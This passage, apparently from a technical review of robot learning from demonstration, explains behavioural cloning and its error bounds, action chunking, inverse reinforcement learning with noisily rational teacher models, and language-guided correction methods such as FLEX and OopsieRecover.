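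With remote control, the teacher steers the robot using a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. This keeps the teacher out of the camera images and records the exact commands the robot received. But the teacher usually cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work slow. Remote control also requires special equipment and some practice.

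A video of a person doing the task is the easiest demonstration to record and needs no robot, but it also leaves out the most. It contains no robot actions or forces, so the learner has to estimate the hand's motion in three dimensions and work out what a two-fingered gripper should do instead. As a compromise, the person can do the task with a hand-held gripper. In *SymSkill*, Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded a person moving kitchen items this way while a motion-capture system tracked the gripper and the objects.

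None of these methods records what the teacher was trying to achieve, which the learner may have to infer separately.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action from the teacher's observation:

1. The teacher performs the task *n* times, and the system records the observation *s* and the action *a* at every step.
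2. The system pools all the pairs (*s*, *a*) into one dataset.
3. A training program adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, until its predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible.
4. The robot then works alone. It observes, carries out the action that the policy predicts, and observes again.

In symbols, training looks for

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of Σ ℓ(π(*s*), *a*)

Π is the set of policies the network can represent, and the sum covers every recorded pair. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. For arm movements, it is often the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements. Training needs no reward function or rollouts.

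This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method that trains a program to label photographs. But a robot's actions determine what it sees next, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, whereas a photo-labelling program's mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next. Suppose the teacher always brought a milk carton to the middle of a shelf, and the robot drifts a centimetre to the left. Its camera now shows a view that none of the recordings contain, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and it may drift further. This gap between the situations in training and those the learner meets when it acts is called distribution shift.

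### How small errors add up

Suppose the task takes *T* steps, and the learner picks a different action from the teacher's with average probability ε in the situations from the demonstrations. Each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1. In the worst case, a single wrong action leads the learner into unfamiliar situations where all its later actions are wrong.

Over the whole task, the chances of a first slip add up to at most ε*T*. A slip can spoil at most all *T* steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most ε*T* × *T*, which gives the bound

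*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π\*) + ε*T*²

where *J* is the expected total cost, π̂ is the learner's policy and π\* is the teacher's. Ross and Bagnell proved this in 2010. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no better general bound exists for a learner about which only ε is known.

A learner with a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task spends about 37 steps off course on average if it cannot recover from a mistake. It is still on course at step *t* only if it got all *t* steps right, which has probability 0.99^*t*, and adding up 1 − 0.99^*t* over the 100 steps gives about 37. If the learner instead recovers from each mistake at once, it spends 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off course on average.

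| Steps in the task | Expected steps off course if no slip is recoverable | Expected steps off course if the learner recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Lengthening the task tenfold, from 10 steps to 100, makes the learner spend about 70 times as many steps off course. Beyond 100 steps the growth slows, because the learner cannot be off course for more steps than the task has.

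Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Ross and colleagues define *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *u*ε*T*. If the teacher can always get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. But in this second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into. Cloning never trains on those, which is why the same paper introduced DAgger, an algorithm in which the teacher says what to do in situations from the learner's own rollouts.

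### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

Researchers long treated the quadratic growth as a basic weakness of cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that a learner can often avoid it without further help from the teacher if it trains with the logarithmic loss, −log π(*a* | *s*). This loss, which is already used to train language models, penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to the action the teacher took.

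For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

The shortfall is how much less total reward the learner earns than the teacher. *R* is the most reward that one run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the formula, so if the only reward is one point for finishing, a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn a point, then *R* equals the task's length, *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

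The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner and the teacher start from the same situation, their runs are identical until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether one follows the learner's run or the teacher's. An error measured over complete demonstrations therefore doesn't grow when the learner acts on its own. This is compatible with the 100-step example, which fixed the error rate at 1% per step, because the theorem limits the chance of any disagreement in a whole run. To stay within the same limit on a longer task, the learner would need a lower error rate per step.

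The result assumes that the set Π contains the teacher's policy. If even the best policy in Π makes some errors, the extra factor of task length can return. The result also assumes that the learner uses the same network throughout the task, as almost all practical systems do. Learning a separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic growth. If the teacher's choices vary at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the task length.

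Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as teachers, and gave each learner the same architecture as its teacher so that the first assumption held. The length of the task made no significant difference for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game *BeamRider*. The shortfall did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complicated policy. Human teachers are a harder case because they react to things that the robot's camera does not show, so the learner's network may be unable to represent what they do.

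### Continuous robot actions

A program that plays a board game can choose exactly the move its teacher chose, but a robot arm that outputs speeds will almost never match the teacher's speeds to the last decimal place. The chance of exact agreement is then zero, so a guarantee based on that chance is useless.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that small mismatches can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. Their result applies to smooth policies that react only to the current state, with any added random noise independent of that state. For such policies, no training method that uses only the demonstrations avoids the problem on every task.

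The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Each teacher's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. The learner could keep both steady by doing nothing, but would then imitate both teachers poorly. If it imitates well, it destabilises one of the systems. For systems that are unstable to begin with, they proved that no method of learning from demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

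These results show that bad cases exist, but they don't show that every robot task is one. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its results did not get worse as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations.

Another way to avoid this problem is action chunking, which robot researchers were already using. The policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them all out before it observes again. In a simulation of one of the bad cases, policies that used chunks of four or eight actions made smaller errors than the same kind of policy acting one step at a time.

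Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained why action chunking should help. In a stable system, errors grow because the learner reacts badly to its own earlier errors. While it carries out a chunk, it does not react, so the system's stability lets the disturbance fade. They proved that with long enough chunks, the error during a rollout stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Predicting a chunk but carrying out only its first action does not help. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to each commanded position.

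For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the teacher's commands during demonstrations, while recording the commands the teacher intended. The recordings then show how the teacher recovers from small errors. Some demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because the noise shifts the path. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that return to the teacher for several rounds.

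Later work disagrees about how much of the benefit of chunking comes from reducing compounding errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that predicts one action at a time, but from an older observation, gets the same reduction, so on this account the reduction comes from the delay rather than the chunk. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to carry out between observations only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. Whether the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current situation had a larger effect, which matters for human teachers because they often act from memory or follow a plan.

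Many VLAs round each movement to one of a fixed set of values to predict actions the way a language model predicts words. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of this rounding grows at most polynomially with task length, again if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also predict the teacher's actions well for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from images with the dashboard covered. The first can predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly from the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the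 car has started to brake, so the network waits for a signal that only its own braking can produce. The second network has less information, but without the light it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

The driving experiment they cited showed the same pattern. A network that saw the preceding moments as well as the present predicted recorded driving better than one that saw only the present, but it drove worse when it controlled the car. In a recording, the driver's last action is an excellent guide to the next one, and a learner that relies on this tends to continue whatever it is already doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen.

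More recordings of the same kind do not fix this, because the accidental cue predicts the demonstrator's action in all of them. For the same reason, testing the learner on demonstrations kept back from training doesn't reveal the fault. It shows up only when the learner performs the task itself, or when the demonstrations include cases where the cue and the real cause don't occur together, such as when a dashboard light is broken.

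### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Cloning has usually needed many demonstrations. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) calculated that three well-known systems used an average of 175 to 250 per task. Their own method needed only one because it had more knowledge about manipulation built in, which left less to learn.

Their method, MT3 (Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer), divides a task into reaching the right starting position and handling the object. The exact path to the starting position rarely matters, so the teacher records only the second part:

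1. The teacher brings the gripper to a suitable position near the object, starts recording and performs the movement. The system stores it with an image that includes depth and a short description, such as "open bottle".
2. When the robot gets a command, it selects the stored demonstrations of the same kind of action. From these it picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of it.
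3. It estimates how the object has moved and turned since the demonstration, moves the starting position of the gripper by the same amount, and plans a path there.
4. It replays the recorded gripper movement without looking again.

The system trains no policy on the tasks, so learning a new task only requires adding a recording to its memory. The networks that compare shapes and estimate positions are trained beforehand. The robot does not react to what it sees during the replay. This rules out the kind of drift that affects cloning, but it also means the robot cannot correct a bad start.

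Dreczkowski and colleagues first compared MT3 with cloning on 12 taught tasks and 8 tasks with new objects, using between 1 and 50 demonstrations per taught task. MT3 did better with three demonstrations than every alternative with 50. But the policy that cloned whole movements was still improving quickly at 50, while the methods that split the task had begun to level off, and the researchers expect cloning to overtake them with enough data. When the same 150 demonstrations covered more objects, cloning improved, but MT3 got worse on the taught tasks because it sometimes chose a demonstration with a different object at a more convenient angle.

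In the main test, one robot learned 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, or about a minute per task. It then tried each task twice, with the objects in new positions, turned by up to 45 degrees and surrounded by 5 to 20 other things. It succeeded in 78.25% of attempts. On 100 further tasks with objects it had not been taught, it succeeded in 68%.

A "task" here is one kind of action on one particular object. Putting a plate in a microwave, for example, accounts for ten of the thousand tasks, which cover 534 distinct kinds of action. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping usually worked more than 80% of the time. Putting a plug into a socket was much harder, because a replayed movement cannot correct an error of a few millimetres. The system also sometimes overlooked small but important features, such as the spout of a kettle, and grasped the kettle the wrong way round. Folding cloth was difficult because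 the robot could not adjust as the material moved.

The test covered one arm and one interaction at a time. For tasks that began with an object in the gripper, the researchers assumed that the robot held it just as in the demonstration. About a fifth of all failures were in these tasks. No obstacles blocked the recorded movements. The researchers did not run cloning on the thousand tasks, so they compared the two methods only in the smaller experiments.

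### Cutting demonstrations into reusable pieces

A person making tea performs many such interactions in a row. SymSkill, which Shao and colleagues developed at the University of Pennsylvania, learns reusable pieces from longer recordings that nobody has divided into steps.

SymSkill cuts a recording into pieces wherever an object starts or stops moving. In one piece, for example, the gripper approaches a banana, and in the next it carries the banana to a plate. A vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) identifies from a few frames which object the banana is moving towards. SymSkill learns what counts as "banana on plate" from the relative positions of the two objects in the recordings. It also infers what must be true before each piece and what changes afterwards. Given a goal such as "banana on plate", a planner searches for a sequence of pieces that achieves it.

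SymSkill learns the movement in each piece as a *dynamical system*, a rule that gives a velocity for every possible position of the gripper:

*v* = Σ γₖ(*x*) **A**ₖ (*x* − *x*\*)

Here *x* is the gripper's position and *x*\* is the target. Each matrix **A**ₖ describes the motion in one region of the demonstrations, and the weights γₖ blend neighbouring regions smoothly. The training program chooses the matrices so that the motion ends at the target wherever it starts. If someone pushes the arm aside, it takes a different path to the same place. An ordinary cloned policy has to learn this recovery from data, but here it is built in. The guarantee covers only the gripper reaching the target, so the task can still fail.

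In a simulated kitchen, SymSkill learned 12 short tasks from 5 to 10 demonstrations each and succeeded in 85% of attempts, with ten attempts per task. Its lowest success rate was 20%, for moving an object from the counter to the stove. Many of the failures in such tasks happened because the arm hit tall containers. When Shao and colleagues switched off SymSkill's failure checks and replanning, its overall success rate fell to 65%. The rate was 3.3% when they replaced the dynamical systems with a common type of cloned policy, but such policies normally train on far more data.

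On a real robot, SymSkill learned from about five minutes of unstructured play with a banana, a block, a pan and some plates. It learned, for example, that it must take the lid off the pan before taking something out. It also wrongly learned that it could pick an object up from the red plate only if the object was also in a "container", because this happened to be true in every recording. This is the same kind of mistake as relying on the brake light, but here a person can read the false condition in a list.

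Shao and colleagues demonstrated tasks of up to 12 steps on the real robot, which recovered when a person closed the lid or moved the plate, but they gave no success rate for these tests. The robot relied on motion capture for the exact position of every object, and a person had labeled each object's type beforehand. In simulation, the researchers kept only one variant of each piece of furniture, such as cabinets that open to the left.

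### Stitching old demonstrations into new tasks

SymSkill reuses whole pieces of a task, while *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* (Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa, 2026) describes how to reuse parts of the movements. If one demonstration goes from the sink to the table, and another crosses its path going from the stove to the cupboard, the robot should be able to get from the sink to the cupboard without another demonstration.

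They first learn a dynamical system from each demonstration, which divides its path into overlapping regions. Each region becomes a point in a network, with a position μ and a direction of motion. The system connects region *i* to region *j* only if the two overlap enough and the motion in *i* points at least partly towards *j*. In their experiments, each connection had the cost

*W*(*i*, *j*) = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² / cos φᵢⱼ

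where φᵢⱼ is the angle between the motion in region *i* and the straight line to region *j*. Long jumps and sharp turns are therefore expensive. A standard shortest-path search, like the one in a satellite navigation system, finds the cheapest route through the network. If the teacher says that a movement is safe in reverse, the system adds a reversed copy of its regions.

The robot can follow the route in two ways. In *stitching*, it uses a single dynamical system fitted to the regions on the route, and it recovers well if something pushes the arm far off course. In *chaining*, it switches between a series of simpler systems. This allows complicated paths that cross themselves, but it is more sensitive to large pushes.

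Freitag and colleagues tested the methods in simulation on 242 pairs of starting points and targets drawn from three sets of demonstrations. Chaining reached the target in 97 to 99% of cases, compared with 19 to 28% for a single dynamical system fitted to all the demonstrations at once. The simulations tested only whether a moving point reached the target and included no objects to grasp.

They then gave a real arm three kinds of demonstration, with two recordings of each: moving from box A to grasp a first object, grasping a second object, and moving from above the first object to box B. The arm combined parts of all three to carry the second object to box B. It also carried the first object to box A by reversing a demonstration. They reported no success rate over repeated attempts. The method plans only the gripper's position and not its orientation, so it could not yet learn to pour. It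 also does not allow for objects that move after the lesson, so the arm could hit a vase that someone had since put in its way.

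## Working out the goal behind what the teacher shows

A robot that works out why its teacher's path curved round a vase can plan a new path when the room changes, whereas a recorded path is no use once someone moves the vase. Researchers call the problem of inferring the goal behind behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

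The learner usually assumes that the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum:

*R*(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) lists the path's *features*, which are measurable properties such as its length or how close it comes to the vase. The weights θ express how much the teacher cares about each feature and whether more of it is good or bad. Typically, designers choose the features and the learner estimates the weights. A planner can then search for the path with the highest reward, even in a room where the teacher never demonstrated anything.

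### The noisily rational teacher

Demonstrations contain mistakes, so the learner cannot assume that the teacher always took the best path. A common assumption is that the teacher is *noisily rational*, which means that better choices are more likely but worse ones are still possible:

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*c*′))

Here *c* is the teacher's choice, *r*(*c*) is its reward, and the sum covers every option *c*′ that the teacher had. The number β sets how reliable the teacher is. If β is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and when β is large, the teacher almost always picks the best option.

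Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based their version of this model on the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that assume the least beyond the evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the formula for a person who accepts choices that fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is.

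Suppose a teacher carries a cup across a table with a laptop on it. The straight path over the laptop has length 1.0, and the path round it has length 1.4. The robot considers two possible goals. Under "keep it short", a path's reward is minus its length. Under "keep it short and avoid the laptop", crossing the laptop costs a further 2. With β = 2, the model gives these chances:

| Goal | Reward for going round | Reward for going over | Chance that the teacher goes round |
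|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it short | −1.4 | −1.0 | 31% |
| Keep it short and avoid the laptop | −1.4 | −3.0 | 96% |

The teacher goes round the laptop. If the robot started with equal probabilities for both goals, Bayes' rule now gives "avoid the laptop" a probability of 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.31), or about 76%. After a second demonstration of the same path, the probability rises to 0.96² / (0.96² + 0.31²), or about 91%. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach of keeping a probability for every candidate reward function, instead of choosing one, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

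The result depends on β. With β = 0.5, the probability that the goal is "avoid the laptop" is only about 61% after one demonstration, because an unreliable teacher might have taken the long way by accident. With β = 5, it is about 89%.

### Goals that the same path cannot separate

Now add another possible goal, "keep it short and keep to the right of the table". The path round the laptop happens to run along the right-hand side, and the straight path does not, so it costs a further 2 under this goal too. Both goals give the teacher's path a 96% chance. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three goals, its beliefs change as follows:

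| Demonstrations of the same path | Keep it short | Avoid the laptop | Keep to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Each demonstration multiplies the probabilities of "avoid the laptop" and "keep to the right" by the same number, so they would still be equally probable after a thousand repetitions. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no path is then better than another.

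The robot may not need to know the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm's policy earns nearly as much of the teacher's true reward as the teacher's own policy does, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any path with the same feature totals as the teacher's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Matching these totals is enough for a robot that will always work at the same table with the laptop in the same place, but it does not tell the robot what to do when the laptop moves.

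Moving the laptop can also reveal the teacher's goal. Suppose the teacher puts it on the right-hand side of the table, so that the right-hand path crosses it and the straight path is clear, and then carries the cup straight across. The chance of this is 99% if the goal is "avoid the laptop" but only 4% if it is "keep to the right". After this demonstration and two in the old arrangement, the probability of "avoid the laptop" is about 90%, and that of "keep to the right" is about 4%.

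*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) turns this idea into a teaching method called FERRET, in which the teacher can correct the scene as well as the robot's movement. An earlier method that learned only from movements could not tell a real preference from an accidental correlation when the two differed only in the scene. FERRET could, but the versions that worked directly from the scene's geometry tended to apply a preference too widely. The researchers have not yet tested whether people would naturally correct the scene. A robot can also look for a question whose answer would show which of the two goals the teacher has in mind.

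A teacher can clarify the goal more directly with words. Masked IRL, a system that MIT AeroAstro credits to Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, combines demonstrations with a spoken or written request. One LLM fills in what a vague request leaves out, for example turning "stay close" into "stay close to the table", and another picks out the details of the scene that matter. According to Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد الروبوتات على فهم تعليمات مبهمة*, Masked IRL identified unstated preferences up to 15% more accurately than comparable systems and needed about a fifth as much demonstration data.

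### Treating other signals as choices

Teachers reveal what they want in other ways too. Jeon and colleagues proposed handling all of them with the same formula, an approach they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. The designer has to specify the options the teacher was choosing from and how each one corresponds to a path the robot could take. These options are often implicit, because nobody shows the teacher a list.

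| Signal | What the teacher could have chosen | The path or paths that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any possible path | The demonstrated path |
| Comparison | Either of two paths | The preferred path |
| Push on the arm | Any possible push at that moment | The robot's planned path, bent by the push |
| Instruction | Any instruction the robot can interpret | All paths that obey the instruction, with equal weight |
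| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | For praise, what the robot did; for blame, what the teacher expected instead |
| State of the room | Any state the room could be in | Whatever people could have done earlier to leave it like this |

The last row covers information that people give without meaning to. If a carpet between the door and the kitchen has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too. The same approach applies when a person switches the robot off but could have let it continue.

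Considering what else the teacher could have said also prevents some overly literal readings. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a teacher who wanted that could have told it to stand still, so that reading is less likely.

To combine signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. This assumes that once the goal is fixed, one signal does not influence the next.

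### Learning from a push

Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then returned to its planned path as soon as the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), had the robot treat a push as evidence that its weights were wrong. It does the following while the task is still under way:

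1. It plans the best path under its current weights, ξ_R, and starts to follow it.
2. When a person pushes the arm, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes the result, ξ_H, as the path that the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

   θ_new = θ + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

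If the bent path stays farther from the laptop than the planned one, the weight on distance from the laptop goes up. The constant α sets how much one push can change the weights. The researchers derived this rule from the noisily rational model using several approximations, because the exact calculation is too slow for a moving arm.

Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, lifted it too high above the table in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third. The participants corrected each fault twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path. With the learning robot, they used significantly less total force and pushed for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with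 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The test was easier than correcting a robot in a real kitchen. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the path they were supposed to want the robot to take. The robot had only two features in each task, its speed and the one whose weight was wrong. With twenty features, a single push away from the laptop might also change the cup's height, its tilt and its distance from the person, and the update rule would adjust the weights for all of them.

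### Teachers who do not fit the model

The noisily rational model treats a teacher's mistakes as random and independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. A teacher who carries cups along the right-hand side out of habit would take the path round the laptop every time. After three demonstrations, the robot would be 97% confident that the teacher cares about the laptop, if the only alternative it considers is "keep it short". Further demonstrations would make it more confident in this false conclusion. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of its teacher may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

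One reply is to choose a better model for each signal, as Jeon and colleagues do for praise and blame. Experiments show that people judge a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a learner that reads each judgement as a fixed score will misunderstand them. Using several kinds of signal may also help, because a habit that distorts a teacher's demonstrations may not distort what the teacher says. However, the formula for combining signals does not by itself detect when they conflict.

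A teacher's detour can also reveal a fact about the world instead of a preference. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, describe a simulated farm where only a plough works on a dirt field. The teacher first walks away from the field to fetch the plough. A learner that explains everything by preferences could conclude that the teacher likes the ground near the plough. Their algorithm, Behavior Aware Modeling (BAM), estimates each task's goal together with a model of how the environment works, which all the tasks share. It can therefore infer that the other tools would have failed, although it never saw anyone try them.

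With demonstrations from a simulated teacher, BAM clearly outperformed both behavioural cloning and ordinary IRL on the farm. In the other environments, it did at least as well as the better of the two. BAM assumes that the teacher understands the environment correctly.

### When the robot has no word for the goal

All of these calculations compare only goals already on the robot's list. If the teacher carries the cup low because it might break, but the robot has no feature for height above the table, the right goal is not on the list. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of whichever wrong goal best fits the demonstration.

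Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate β as well as the weights. If some goal on the list explains the teacher's behaviour well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns as usual. If none does, the estimate is low, so the robot treats the behaviour as close to random and changes its weights very little. In the cup example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 had a similar effect, reducing the robot's confidence in its conclusion from 76% to 61%.

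This limits the damage but does not reveal what the teacher wanted. The method can also miss the problem because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with many features can usually find some combination that fits one push fairly well, and will treat the rest as noise. It takes many different corrections to show that no single goal explains them all. They tested the method only on movement planning with a few features.

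### FLEX: editing the list of features

A teacher who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the missing feature outright. Audrey Lee, Nathan Dennler and colleagues at MIT and New York University use such sentences to edit the robot's list in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). Their system, FLEX, takes the features from the teacher's words and the weights from demonstrations. For each correction, it has GPT-4o carry out up to three edits in order:

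1. *Add.* The LLM judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. *Generalise.* The LLM infers a broader intention, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. It then rewrites the matching features, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device.
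3. *Mask.* The LLM checks each feature and removes those that don't matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then uses the noisily rational model to estimate the weights for the edited list. The whole process takes about five seconds, according to OKDiario's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café*.

The researchers first tested FLEX on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where the worst possible path scores 0 and the best scores 1. When a correction required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored 0.83. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78. That method was also erratic, scoring 0.64 on the simplest scenario and 0.99 on a harder one.

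A simulated arm then received five corrections in a row as the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

In a user study, 12 participants each typed five corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant. Its lead in ratings for performing the task was significant only over the method that adds features. The participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence. As in the 2017 study, the researchers had told participants what to want.

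FLEX depends on an LLM's common sense. An LLM can guess that someone who protects a laptop from coffee also wants to protect a phone. It has much less basis for guessing the preferences of a household that doesn't mind spills on an old phone but worries about one particular tablecloth, and the researchers say the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also ignores what a sentence implies about the weights. If the teacher says "even further away from the laptop", the robot learns nothing new from the words because it already has the feature.

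### OopsieRecover: a reason with a condition attached

FLEX builds the reward function that its robot plans with. A VLA has no reward function to edit, since it produces movements directly from images and a command. The simplest way to correct a VLA in words is to adjust its movements. In Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". An LLM turns the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds that movement to the VLA's own commands in later attempts. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, one correction per run raised its success at picking up and placing a new object from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30.

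This correction doesn't include a reason, so the system cannot determine when to apply it. When Kwon and colleagues applied one to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures. By their count, more than 70% of the instructions that failed did so because the VLA had the wrong target or plan. A small adjustment to a movement cannot fix an error of that kind, such as choosing the wrong bowl.

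Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, infer both a reason and the condition under which it applies. The teacher takes over when the robot is about to fail, guides it to a better position, and explains the correction in a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The path alone would not show which property of the movement mattered, and the sentence alone would not show how much tilt is too much. The system combines them as follows:

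1. A vision-language model identifies the objects and parts involved. The system tracks them as sets of points in three dimensions, before and during the takeover.
2. The vision-language model writes a short program called a *gated cost*:

   *C* = *C*_gate × (*C*_correction + λ *C*_task)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, for example while the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, such as the mug's tilt. The task term, with weight λ, keeps the robot working towards its goal.
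3. The system sets an alarm threshold from the moments just before the teacher took over, assuming the fault had by then become bad enough to prompt the takeover.
4. It tests the program against the recordings. The cost must be higher before the takeover than during the teacher's correction, and the alarm must go off before the takeover. If the program fails on any correction of the same type, the vision-language model revises it.

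The VLA does not change. When the alarm goes off in a later task, the system gets several possible short movements from the VLA, predicts where each would move the objects, and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

Bahety and colleagues tested this on three real tasks, including loading a coffee pod, with three to six corrections per task. The robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, fine-tuning the VLA on the teachers' interventions helped only when the objects started where they had been during the correction, whereas OopsieRecover's improvement also carried over to new positions and new rooms.

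On a simulated task with a coffee mug, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, while the fine-tuned VLA reached 28%. According to the paper's text, the fine-tuned VLA also had eight corrections, but a caption gives three times as many. In a separate test, the system learned from a single correction not to hit the machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided a collision every time.

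The method can express only reasons that concern the positions of visible things. It cannot express "Don't squeeze the bread" because the program has no term for force. The system also relies on accurate tracking, and it cannot recover if none of the candidate movements is good. Its tests check whether a reason fits the recorded corrections, but more than one reason may fit, as with the laptop and the right-hand side of the table.

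## Getting the learner to ask before it acts

After five trips along the same path with the cup, the robot still considered "avoid the laptop" and "keep to the right" equally likely. It could ask, "Are you keeping the cup away from the laptop?" A truthful yes or no would rule out one of the two goals.

Some learners already ask many questions. VAL asks about every step it doesn't know, and STARS has the teacher confirm every goal. But each question interrupts someone, so a learner needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

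### What an answer is worth

Researchers often measure a learner's uncertainty by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

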